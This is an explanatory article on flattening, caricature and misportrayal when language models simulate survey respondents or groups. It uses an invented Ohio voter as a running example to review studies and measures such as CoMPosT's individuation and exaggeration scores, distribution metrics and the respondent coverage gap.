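# Flattening and Caricature When Language Models Simulate Particular People and Groups

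## What does it mean for a language model to simulate someone?

Flattening and caricature are distortions that appear when a language model answers questions as a particular person or as a member of a group. A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Flattening removes real differences among people who share a description. Caricature exaggerates whatever sets the described person apart, at the expense of the topic. Researchers have built scores to measure caricature.

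The model receives a description, called a *persona*, and its output is a *simulation*. A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated survey respondents, each with a different persona. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews why behavioural scientists want silicon samples. The samples cost little and take almost no time to produce. They might also stand in for elites and small minorities whom surveys rarely reach, for respondents who would tire of a long questionnaire, and for people from the past.

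Suppose a pollster wants to know whether Ruth, a 67-year-old retired nurse in rural Ohio who votes Republican, supports a wind farm planned for her county. The pollster can't reach her, so they ask a language model to answer in her place. Ruth and all the figures about her below are invented.

### From text prediction to an answer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and gives every possible next token a probability, written P(next token | tokens so far). A program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

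Small changes in the text can shift the probabilities a great deal. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is not; put "eat" in place of "come" and the order reverses. The example comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, and a persona works in the same way. Given only the question about the wind farm, a model might put a probability of 0.60 on "yes". With Ruth's description in front of the question, the figure might fall to 0.35:

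P(yes | question) = 0.60  
P(yes | persona, question) = 0.35

The model is the same for both lines. The 0.35 is an estimate of how a document with this opening would continue. It matches the opinions of people like Ruth only to the extent that the training text records those opinions in the right proportions. That text also includes much that others wrote about people like Ruth.

The model also doesn't settle on one Ruth before it answers. Shanahan and colleagues compare the process to a game of twenty questions in which the answering player never picks an object and only keeps each reply consistent with the earlier ones. If such a player is asked to reveal the object and the reply is then regenerated, the new reply may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, Ruth's persona doesn't specify whether her brother leases land to the wind company, so one continuation may say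 that he does and another may not. A pollster who samples a hundred separate answers is therefore drawing a hundred times from the characters who fit the description, rather than asking one woman a hundred times.

### Ways of specifying the person

The least detailed persona is a demographic label, such as "a Republican woman from Ohio". A backstory gives more facts in connected prose, often in the first person. Argyle and colleagues built backstories from survey records, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican."

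A pollster who had once interviewed Ruth could give the model the transcript, or her answers to earlier surveys. The result is a *digital twin*, a simulation of one particular living person. In the best-known example, which Hullman and colleagues discuss, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. Participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and answered it again two weeks later. The simulations were 85% as accurate at reproducing participants' answers as the participants themselves were. For example, if Ruth repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks, a twin that matches 68% of them scores 85% (68/80).

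All of these methods work by changing the text before the question. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's parameters, by training it further on a person's writings or answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on participants' earlier survey answers.

A famous name is a special case because the name alone can point to a large body of training text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs some representation of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches well. Ruth has published nothing, so her name adds little to her description.

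### Base models and assistants

Developers build a modern chatbot in two stages. They first train a model only to predict text, which produces a *base model*. In an example from Marks and colleagues, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's ending, David writes a lukewarm reference. A plausible ending depends on what each character knows and wants, so training on prediction alone already equips a model to portray many sorts of people.

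In the second stage, *assistant training*, developers use dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the model's parameters to favour helpful, accurate and harmless replies. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage refines one of the many characters the base model can produce, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is.

The distinction matters for Ruth because the pollster will probably use a chatbot. A base model continues an interview transcript in which Ruth is speaking, whereas a chatbot is told to play Ruth and may produce an assistant's performance of her. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) call this second-order simulation and suggest that it may explain differences they found between the two kinds of model.

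They also separate two tasks that earlier work often treated as one. In *emulation*, the model answers as one respondent after another and the researcher counts the answers. In *estimation*, the researcher asks the model what share of a group would choose each option. The pollster could have the model answer as two hundred people like Ruth, or ask it what percentage of older rural Republicans in Ohio support wind farms. A model may do well at one task and badly at the other, and assistant training seems to affect them differently.

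### The original hope

The term *silicon sample* comes from a 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues in *Political Analysis*. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. They argued that the model contained many biases, each tied to a kind of speaker, whereas critics at the time mostly treated bias as a single defect of a whole model. Giving GPT-3 the right persona, they argued, could produce the attitudes of the matching group. They named this property *algorithmic fidelity*, which they defined as the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those within human subpopulations. They set four criteria for it.

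1. Social Science Turing Test: readers cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
2. Backward Continuity: readers can infer key elements of the persona from the responses. A reader of Ruth's simulated answers should be able to guess how she votes.
3. Forward Continuity: the responses follow naturally from the persona in form, tone and content.
4. Pattern Correspondence: the responses show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

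They proposed no numerical thresholds and asked for repeated support across groups, measures and data sources.

Internet text does not represent the electorate, so they took their personas from real surveys. If V is a vote and B a backstory, the share of votes in a population is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The first factor, how a person with a given background votes, comes from the model, and the second, how common each background is, comes from a representative survey.

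In their first study, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Human evaluators judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists to be written by humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% expected by chance.

The second study gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters, and recorded which presidential candidate it favoured for each. For 2012 the model put the average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney at 0.391, and the survey's figure was 0.404. For Donald Trump the figures were 0.432 against 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 against 0.412 in 2020, an election later than the model's training text. Across respondents, simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three years.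 (The measure is a tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two underlying leanings agree when the data hold only two options.)

In the third study, the model received eleven of a respondent's survey answers and predicted the twelfth. Pairs of questions whose answers were strongly associated in the human data were also strongly associated in the simulated data, and those with weak associations in the human data had weak ones in the simulated data.

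The personas used to predict votes included party identification and ideology, which nearly reveal a person's vote on their own. Among strong partisans the correlation was 0.99 or higher in every year. Among pure independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and then 0.02 in 2020, when the model matched 53% of their votes, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists expect independents to be hard to predict, which is fair. Still, the contrast suggests that party labels accounted for a good part of the overall result.

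Researchers also disagreed about what such a match can show. Argyle and colleagues took it as a sign that human-like associations between concepts underlie the model's output. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* distinguishes similar outputs from similar processes, and warns against treating alignment with human data as an explanation of human thought.

The study tested one early model on one country and a subject with plentiful English text. Later results have been uneven. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites work on the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. It also cites a review of 25 studies, which found that simulations were accurate for some outcomes but distorted groups for others. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in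 Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) simulated 277 professional philosophers and found that the real ones disagreed with one another considerably more than the simulated ones did.

### The average, the spread and the individual

These results conflict partly because researchers define success differently. A simulation can aim to match a group's average answer, the spread of answers within the group, or each individual's answer. Ahn and colleagues call these levels item-mean, distributional and individual fidelity.

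Suppose Ruth has four neighbours who fit her description exactly, and each rates the wind farm from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Two simulations are meant to reproduce their ratings.

| | Real rating | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Carl | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Dana | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Joe | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Mae | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |
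| Average error per person | – | 28 | 44 |

Both simulations get the average right. Simulation A erases the disagreement by giving everyone the same rating. Simulation B contains the right five ratings but assigns them to the wrong people, so it preserves the spread but misrepresents Ruth badly. Because A has the smaller average error, a researcher who judged the two by accuracy alone would prefer it.

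Ahn and colleagues examined 52 empirical papers that use simulated answers. By their criteria, 35 tested only the average, 11 tested the distribution, and 6 compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. All six used error or agreement measures on which a uniform prediction can also score well, and none reported a comparison with such a prediction.

Ahn and colleagues then rescored the predictions that Argyle and colleagues had released, using four items from the 2016 survey. The simulated answers varied almost exactly as much as the real ones, with a typical ratio of simulated to human standard deviation of 0.99. But the squared correlation between the predicted and actual departures from the average was about 11%, where perfect predictions would reach 100%. Using the average of the other respondents' answers to predict each person's answer was more accurate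 than using GPT-3. That baseline needs real answers to the same question, which a pollster without a survey does not have, so the result does not make the simulation worthless, but it does show how little the simulation captured about particular people. Argyle and colleagues had not claimed otherwise, since they wrote that algorithmic fidelity does not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual.

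The level that matters depends on how the simulation is used. Forecasting the county's referendum requires the average answer. A planner who wants to know how bitter the dispute will be needs the spread of answers, and anyone who wants to speak for Ruth needs her own answer.

### What a person would think on reflection

All of this concerns what Ruth would tell a pollster today. Suppose she opposes the wind farm because a neighbour told her, wrongly, that turbines poison wells. Her *considered view* is what she would endorse after reflection, with information and reasoning that are better by some stated standard. She might then support the wind farm, or she might still oppose it because the turbines would stand on a ridge she loves.

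One standard comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls began with *considered judgments*, which a person makes when she has the ability, opportunity and desire to decide rightly. Ruth should be calm and reasonably well informed, with no money at stake. She then looks for general principles that fit her judgments, and revises both until they agree. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she only makes her initial opinions consistent. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from elsewhere, and her views may change greatly. Considered judgments are thus where the process starts, while a considered view, in the sense used here, is closer to its result. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully complete the process.

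The other standard comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a proposal for what an extremely capable AI system should aim for. In its main example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's term, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. *Extrapolated* volition extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The word *coherent* restricts the proposal to wishes on which many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree.

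Yudkowsky used the term *distance* for how far an extrapolation strays from the actual person. The distance is short if Ruth would readily change her mind after reading a report about the wells, and longer if she would first need years of study and argument. At the greatest distances, her present self would not understand the conclusion. He advised people trying to help a friend to go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people are unreliable at extrapolating and strongly tempted to meddle.

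The two standards differ in who does the reflecting. In reflective equilibrium the person does it, and a principle counts only once that person accepts it. In Yudkowsky's proposal a machine does it on the person's behalf, perhaps with a complete readout of the person's brain, whereas a language model that plays Ruth has only a few sentences about her.

Asking a model for people's considered views is nonetheless understandable. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that many people have no informed opinion for a pollster to collect, and proposes having them write out their views and then revise them. This takes too much time to do with a whole county, and it can't be done with people who have died. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes a choice that designers of AI systems also face, between serving people's immediate preferences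 and serving the values they would hold with better information and more time to deliberate. Designers who choose the latter need some estimate of those values.

In most cases the reflection has not taken place. If the pollster eventually reaches Ruth by telephone, her answer will show whether the simulation of her present opinion was right. An estimate of what she would think after months of study can't be checked this way unless she does the studying, so any inference from a simulation to a considered view is much harder to test.

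## How is caricature measured?

Suppose the simulated Ruth opposes the wind farm because she distrusts big government and believes in personal responsibility. The pollster may find this convincing even if it is a caricature. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) note in *CoMPosT* that people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little contact with. Researchers can also check whether a simulation reproduces a known survey result, but only for questions that real people have already answered, and mostly for multiple-choice ones. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang therefore devised a score for free text that needs no human answers.

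One definition of caricature in simulations comes from earlier writing on drawn caricatures. A cartoonist exaggerates the features that set a politician apart, so that viewers can still recognise her. By this definition, a simulation is a caricature only if it shows both *individuation* and *exaggeration*.

### Three sets of texts

CoMPosT stands for context, model, persona and topic, the four choices that specify a simulation. The context is the setting of the answer, such as a forum post or an interview. Keeping the context and the model fixed, the researcher generates 100 texts from each of three prompts. For a conservative's view of wind farms, the prompts would be:

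1. Target simulation: "A conservative person posted the following comment on wind farms to an online forum."
2. Default-persona simulation: the same prompt, with "A person" in place of "A conservative person".
3. Default-topic simulation: the first prompt without the words "on wind farms".

The default-persona texts show how the model writes about wind farms when the prompt names no persona, and the default-topic texts show how it writes as a conservative when the prompt names no topic. Neither set is neutral. Earlier research found that language models tend to write from a Western, white and male perspective unless told otherwise, so a group close to that default may look less distinctive than it is.

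### Individuation

To measure individuation, the researcher tests whether a program can tell the target texts from the default-persona texts. The program first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then trains a classifier on 80% of the texts from both sets and uses it to predict which set each remaining text came from. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on those remaining texts. Random guessing would score 0.5 because the two sets are the same size.

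When the paper introduces the classifier, it mistakenly calls the comparison set the default-topic simulation. The symbol beside that term and the rest of the method refer to the default-persona simulation. That is the right comparison for anyone repeating the method, because the aim is to find out what changes when the persona is added and the topic stays the same.

A high individuation score doesn't prove caricature, because groups do differ. If older rural Republicans worry more than other people about losing farmland, a good simulation of Ruth should mention farmland, and the classifier will recognise the simulation easily. The score also depends on how much the texts vary. In Cheng and colleagues' interview setting, answers varied less than forum posts did, so every persona scored above 0.95, including "man" and "woman", and the scores were too similar to show which personas the model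 caricatures.

### Exaggeration

The second score places each text on a scale from the topic to the persona. The researcher compares the default-topic texts with the default-persona texts and keeps the words that appear significantly more often in one set than in the other. For a conservative persona and the topic "personal care and style", the persona words included "government", "values", "responsibility" and "traditional", and the topic words included "skincare", "products" and "confidence".

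Each word receives an embedding, the average over the sentences in which it occurs. Subtracting the average topic word from the average persona word gives the *persona-topic axis*:

V = average embedding of persona words − average embedding of topic words

The researcher then calculates how closely each text's embedding points in the direction of V. The measure is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. If c stands for the average similarity of a set of texts, then

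exaggeration = (c_target − c_default-persona) / (c_default-topic − c_default-persona)

Suppose c is −0.20 for an unspecified person writing about wind farms, 0.30 for a conservative writing with no set topic, and 0.10 for a conservative writing about wind farms. The exaggeration score is (0.10 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that the conservative's comments on wind farms lean no further towards the persona words than the unspecified person's, and a score of 1 would mean that they lean as far as the conservative's comments with no set topic. The paper describes the score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't enforce those limits, and a text more extreme than the comments with no set topic would score above 1.

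### What the scores showed

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. They used 15 personas, one of which was simply "person". For the forum, they used 30 pairs of topics, each pair with a general and a specific wording. For the interviews, they used 30 contentious questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

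All the personas could be told apart from the default more often than expected by chance. In forum posts, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Asked for a comment on how to read guitar music, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote about self-expression and an accepting guitar community, while its "man" persona praised a clear guide to sheet music. In interviews, the 80-year-old persona was also among the most exaggerated, so a simulation of Ruth may also be exaggerated.

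General, uncontroversial topics produced the most exaggeration. The scores fell as the researchers narrowed the topic step by step from "health" to the best thing someone had done for their mental health in a dark period. They recommend asking about specific topics, so the pollster should ask Ruth about turbines on a particular ridge rather than about energy.

A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. When given no topic, GPT-4 had women recommend vacuum cleaners and men recommend laptops, so the persona end of the axis for "woman" consisted of words such as "vacuum" and "suction". A simulated woman's comment about holidays is unlikely to resemble a vacuum review, which may explain why simulated women scored low even though their texts contained several other gender stereotypes.

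The method needs no human answers, which is its greatest strength but also its main weakness. Both reference sets come from the model, so the score measures how far the persona displaces the topic, but not how much a real member of the group would have brought up the same themes.

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Lamia, Hossain and Khan, 2025) ran into this difficulty when applying the method to retellings of 197 events from 2000 to early 2025. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, described each event once as someone directly affected and once as someone at a distance. For a mine collapse in Afghanistan, the speakers were a survivor and a government official. The classifier distinguished directly affected speakers from the default with 92.3% accuracy and distant speakers with 94.9%. Average exaggeration was 0.458 for directly affected speakers and 0.384 for distant ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0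 Flash showed a similar gap. The researchers regard the gap as a sign of stronger caricature. But a real survivor would also talk about herself more than an official would, and the study had no real accounts for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that the method may count expressive writing as exaggeration.

### Comparing the spread of answers

Researchers need people's real answers to find out whether a simulation of those people departs from them. Suppose Ruth's neighbours rate the wind farm from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent of them choose 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. One simulator always answers 3, while another draws each answer at random from this distribution.

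*Mean error* is the difference between the simulated average and the real average. Both simulators average 3, as the neighbours do, so both have a mean error of 0.

*Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. For the neighbours it is 0.1×4 + 0.2×1 + 0.4×0 + 0.2×1 + 0.1×4 = 1.2. The *variance ratio* is the simulated variance divided by the real variance. It is 1 when the simulation has as much disagreement as the real group and below 1 when it has less. The ratio is 0 for the simulator that always answers 3.

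*Entropy* is a measure of how hard it is to guess an answer. If p is the share of people who choose an option, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options.

The neighbours' entropy is 2.12 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five equally popular options, and the constant simulator's is 0. Unlike variance, entropy also works for options that have no order, such as political parties.

*Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that answers must move to turn one set of shares into the other. To turn a row of 3s into the neighbours' answers, 40% of the answers must move one step and 20% must move two, so the distance is (0.4 × 1) + (0.2 × 2) = 0.8.

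*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint M, the average of the two shares for each option:

JSD = H(M) − ½ [H(real) + H(simulated)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For the constant simulator it is 1.46 − ½ (2.12 + 0) = 0.40. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which here is 0.63.

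Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on how far apart two options are. If every neighbour answered 5, a simulator that always answered 4 and one that always answered 1 would both have a divergence of 1, but their Wasserstein distances would be 1 and 4. Wasserstein distance is therefore more informative for ordered scales.

### Comparing individuals

None of these measures takes account of which neighbour gave which answer. *Individual accuracy* does, since it is the share of people whose simulated answer matches their real one. The simulator that always answers 3 is right about the 40% of neighbours who chose 3. For the simulator that draws from the true shares, the chance of a match is the sum of the squared shares:

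0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.26

The second simulator reproduces the group's disagreement perfectly but is right only 26% of the time. Judging simulators by accuracy alone therefore favours flattening, as it did with Ruth and her four neighbours.

Accuracy can even be higher for the constant simulator than for one that uses some information about individuals. Suppose a third simulator copies the real answers of 15% of the neighbours, chosen at random, and draws the rest from the true shares. It matches 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.26 = 37% of the answers. *Correlation* can detect the individual information that accuracy misses here. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely people with above-average real answers also receive above-average simulated ones.

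| Measure | Always answers 3 | Draws from the true shares | Copies 15%, draws the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance ratio | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy (real: 2.12) | 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual accuracy | 40% | 26% | 37% |
| Correlation | undefined | 0 | 0.15 |

The values are those expected in a large group. The first simulator's correlation is undefined because its answers never vary. Correlation also misses constant errors, so a simulator that rated everyone exactly one point too high would still have a correlation of 1. For this reason, correlation should be reported with the mean error and the variance ratio. Accuracy scores for digital twins, covered in a later section, have the further problem that people don't always repeat their own answers.

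### Comparing whole respondents

A simulation can match the share of people who give each answer to every question and still get the combinations of answers wrong. Suppose half of a county's residents support both wind and solar farms and the other half oppose both. In a simulation of that county, half the residents support only wind and half support only solar. Both the real and simulated counties split 50–50 on each question, but no simulated resident holds the same pair of views as a real one.

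Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, designed a test for this. They treat each person's complete set of answers as a point and measure the distance between two points by averaging the differences across questions. For every real person, they find the nearest simulated person. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst without depending on a few outliers. Dividing this by the same quantity among real people gives the *respondent coverage gap*:

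RCG = d₉₅(real → nearest simulated) / d₉₅(real → nearest other real person)

A value of 1 means that the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another sample of real people would be. When the researchers replaced the simulated sample with a second human one, the value averaged 1.001 and 1.000 on their two surveys.

They also ran the comparison in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest real one, and called the result the *off-support ratio*. If the coverage gap is above 1 and this ratio is below 1, the simulated people cluster near typical respondents and leave out unusual ones. Kumagae and Kaneko call this *contraction* and link it to flattening. If both are above 1, some simulated people have combinations of answers far from anyone's in the sample. They link this second pattern to misportrayal, portraying a group as outsiders imagine it. That link is looser,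 because an improbable combination of answers need not match how outsiders imagine the group.

The tests covered six models and 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. Each prompt described a person by up to eight attributes, such as sex and age, and included up to three of that person's earlier simulated answers. The researchers also built two statistical baselines from the real data. *Marginals* draws each answer separately from the real shares for that question, so a simulated respondent's answers are unrelated to one another. A *Gaussian copula* matches those shares and also reproduces the correlations between pairs of questions.

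| Respondent coverage gap | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Marginals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six models, answer shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models covered the real respondents less well than did simulated people whose answers were drawn at random. This comparison favours the baselines, because they had access to the real answers while the models had only the descriptions. The last row gives a fairer comparison, in which the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the real shares on each question. Every model then did better than Marginals. The models thus seem to partly capture how opinions go together, though less well than the copula does.

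Some of the shortfall also depended on the settings. Including all of a simulated person's earlier answers in the prompt lowered the gap for every model, and two larger models then had slightly smaller gaps than Marginals on the election survey. No setting made any model's gap as small as the copula's. Generating more simulated people reduced the gap slowly. With 10,000 for every 100 real people, the three models tested at that scale still had gaps between 1.09 and 1.13, while Marginals had reached 1.00.

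Older measures would not have detected most of this. Among the generators whose answer shares matched the human shares, the average Jensen-Shannon distance stayed between 0.08 and 0.11, while the coverage gap ranged from 1.04 to 1.16. Kumagae and Kaneko used American surveys and short demographic personas, and did not test life-story personas or fine-tuned models.

### Telling real respondents from simulated ones

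Another way to compare whole respondents is with a classifier. In CoMPosT, the classifier compares one set of model texts with another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) trained a classifier to tell simulated people from real ones, as part of an audit of 37 models based on psychometrics, the science of measuring attitudes and traits with questionnaires.

The real data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work in the spring of 2020. Each model received profiles of 100 of them, each listing 11 facts such as age, role and length of service, and filled in the questionnaire for each person. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen simulated person as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The median AUC across models was 0.99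 and the lowest was 0.97. For respondents generated by a Gaussian copula it was 0.39, so the classifier could not pick them out.

An AUC of 0.99, like individuation, shows that two sets differ but not how. Other parts of the audit point to flattening. The standard deviation of the simulated answers to a question was typically 0.55 times the human value for work performance and 0.47 times for work engagement (about 0.30 and 0.22 as variance ratios). The models avoided the ends of the scale and chose the midpoint too often. They also blurred distinctions between related traits that were clear in the employees' own answers. This problem belongs with measures of correlation across issues, which a later section covers.

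The audit found less sign of exaggeration. The researchers changed only one fact in a profile and had the model answer again. Turning a non-manager into a manager, or the reverse, moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, while real managers and non-managers differed by 0.46. Changing the level of education moved them by 0.33, against a human difference of 0.44, though only 15 of the employees had no more than secondary education. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data showed no reliable difference. On average, the models got the size of group differences about right. This is compatible with the GPT-4 results of 2023, because a model can't make a speech about identity in a multiple-choice questionnaire, and an 11-fact profile gives it much more information than a single label.

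The audit also combined five components, including answer shares, correlations and group differences, into one score with a maximum of 1. The best model scored 0.81. A copula built from the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 people scored 0.89. The leading model was still easy to tell from humans, with an AUC of 0.98, so a model can score well overall and still differ obviously from people. These results come from one small sample from one country, collected during a lockdown.

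### Which measure answers which question

The choice of measure depends on what the researcher wants to know and what human data they have. A pollster with no survey of Ruth's county can calculate only the first two measures in this table.

| Question | Measure | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the persona change the answers? | Individuation | None |
| Does the persona displace the topic? | Exaggeration | None |
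| Is the group's average right? | Mean error | The group's average |
| Is there enough disagreement? | Variance ratio, entropy | The share choosing each option |
| Are the answer shares right? | Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon divergence | The share choosing each option |
| Is the difference between two groups the right size? | Change one fact and compare with the human difference | Answers from both groups |
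| Does the simulation tell members of a group apart? | Correlation, with accuracy | Each person's answer |
| Is there a simulated person close to each real one? | Respondent coverage gap | Complete questionnaires |
| Is there a real person close to each simulated one? | Off-support ratio | Complete questionnaires |
| Are simulated respondents distinguishable from real ones? | Classifier | Complete questionnaires |

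Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė likewise base their advice on which properties of the data a study needs. They consider a language model good enough for a pilot study that needs only the direction of an effect. They recommend a statistical baseline such as the copula for working out how many participants a study needs, which depends on how much people's answers vary. They found no support for using any of the 37 models in place of human respondents.

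## Do simulated group members sound like insiders or outsiders?

The pollster could ask a student in Cleveland to answer as Ruth would. The student might talk about guns, church and distrust of Washington, while Ruth might talk about her grandchildren and the ridge. If a simulation of Ruth resembles the student's answer more than hers, it is misportrayal, because it shows her group as outsiders imagine it. To detect this directly, researchers need answers from both insiders and outsiders.

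Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, collected answers from both insiders and outsiders. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States through an online platform. For each of 16 identities, 100 people who held the identity answered as themselves, and 100 people who did not hold it answered as they thought a member would. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability.

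In July and August 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored was trained on examples that excluded moralising answers, which let them check whether safety training caused the results. They prompted each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers per identity and question.

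The nine questions asked for free text and fell into four kinds.

| Kind | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent: the question is about having the identity | 1 | What is it like to be a woman in American society today? |
| Relevant: the identity may affect the answer | 2 | What are your thoughts on immigration? |
| Subjective: the respondent judges or rewrites a text | 3 | Is this message toxic, and why? |
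| Coverage: the researcher wants a wide range of ideas | 3 | What harm might come from an app for renting personalities? |

For the second kind, the researchers used a national election survey to find the political topics on which the groups differed most. Only the first three kinds involved a comparison with people.

### Which groups the models misportrayed

The researchers first removed phrases such as "as a woman", which would have made the match trivial. They then compared the answers using six measures of distance. Two measures compared the answers' words and two compared their embeddings. In both cases, one measure took the average distance between all pairs of answers and the other took the distance to the nearest human answer. For the last two measures, the researchers rated each answer on a five-point scale, such as how hard it made life sound, and compared the distributions and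 averages of the ratings. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per question.

On the contingent question, the simulated White person was significantly closer to the outsiders than to the insiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons, the person with impaired vision in 18, and the non-binary person in 16. On the two political questions, the non-binary person was significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 of the 48 comparisons, the person with impaired vision and the member of Generation Z in 27 each, and the woman in 26, but the White person in only 15. When GPT-4 answered the immigration question as a person with impaired vision, its response focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border.

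The researchers found no misportrayal on the subjective tasks, because identity had little effect on how people judged a message or rewrote it in a positive tone, and little effect on the models' answers.

The 24 comparisons behind these counts are not independent, because each set of six measures the same texts. Insiders and outsiders also often did not differ significantly from each other, and when the two groups say nearly the same thing, being closer to one of them means little. They differed most clearly for identities such as "Black person" and "Black woman", which are not the ones with the highest counts.

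A model's answers can also be closer to outsiders' than to insiders' and still differ from both. For race, and for race combined with gender, outsiders tended to describe a group's life as harder than insiders did, and the models described it as harder still. Suppose insiders average 3 on the five-point scale, outsiders 3.5 and the model 4.5. The model counts as closer to the outsiders, although its rating is higher than either group's. GPT-4 overstated the difficulty more for White men and women than for Black men and women.

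Some of the human answers may also have come from a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers to the contingent question for four identities and judged that 6 of the 100 outsiders imitating non-binary people had probably used one, compared with 2 of the 100 insiders. For women the figures were 8 and 0. The researchers could not identify such answers reliably enough to remove them. A few machine-written answers among the outsiders could make the model seem closer to outsiders on the nearest-answer measures, because the closest match to a model's text may well be another model's text. This can't explain all the results, since the imbalance ran the other way for men, with 5 insiders and no outsiders, and the other measures depend less on a few answers. Still, the results for women and non-binary people are less secure than they look from the counts alone.

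### Flattening as a separate finding

Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied answers than insiders did, for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure of diversity. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale.

When asked about being non-binary, the models repeatedly described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used "they". Their answers lacked details that real participants gave. One participant identified as transmasculine and used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about who other people think "qualifies" as non-binary.

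A model can flatten a group without misportraying it, for example by repeating one real insider's answer a hundred times. It can also misportray a group while giving varied answers, if those answers reproduce a hundred different outsiders' guesses. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the training objective. A later section examines that claim and the evidence from newer models.

### Why a label might call up outsiders

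Their explanation of misportrayal starts with the training text. Most online writing doesn't record its author's race, gender or disability. A blind woman who reviews a toaster rarely mentions that she is blind. The words "a blind person" often appear in text about blind people, and sighted people may have written at least as much of that text as blind people have. A prompt that contains the label therefore leads the model to continue that sort of text, and the toaster review doesn't influence how it simulates a blind person.

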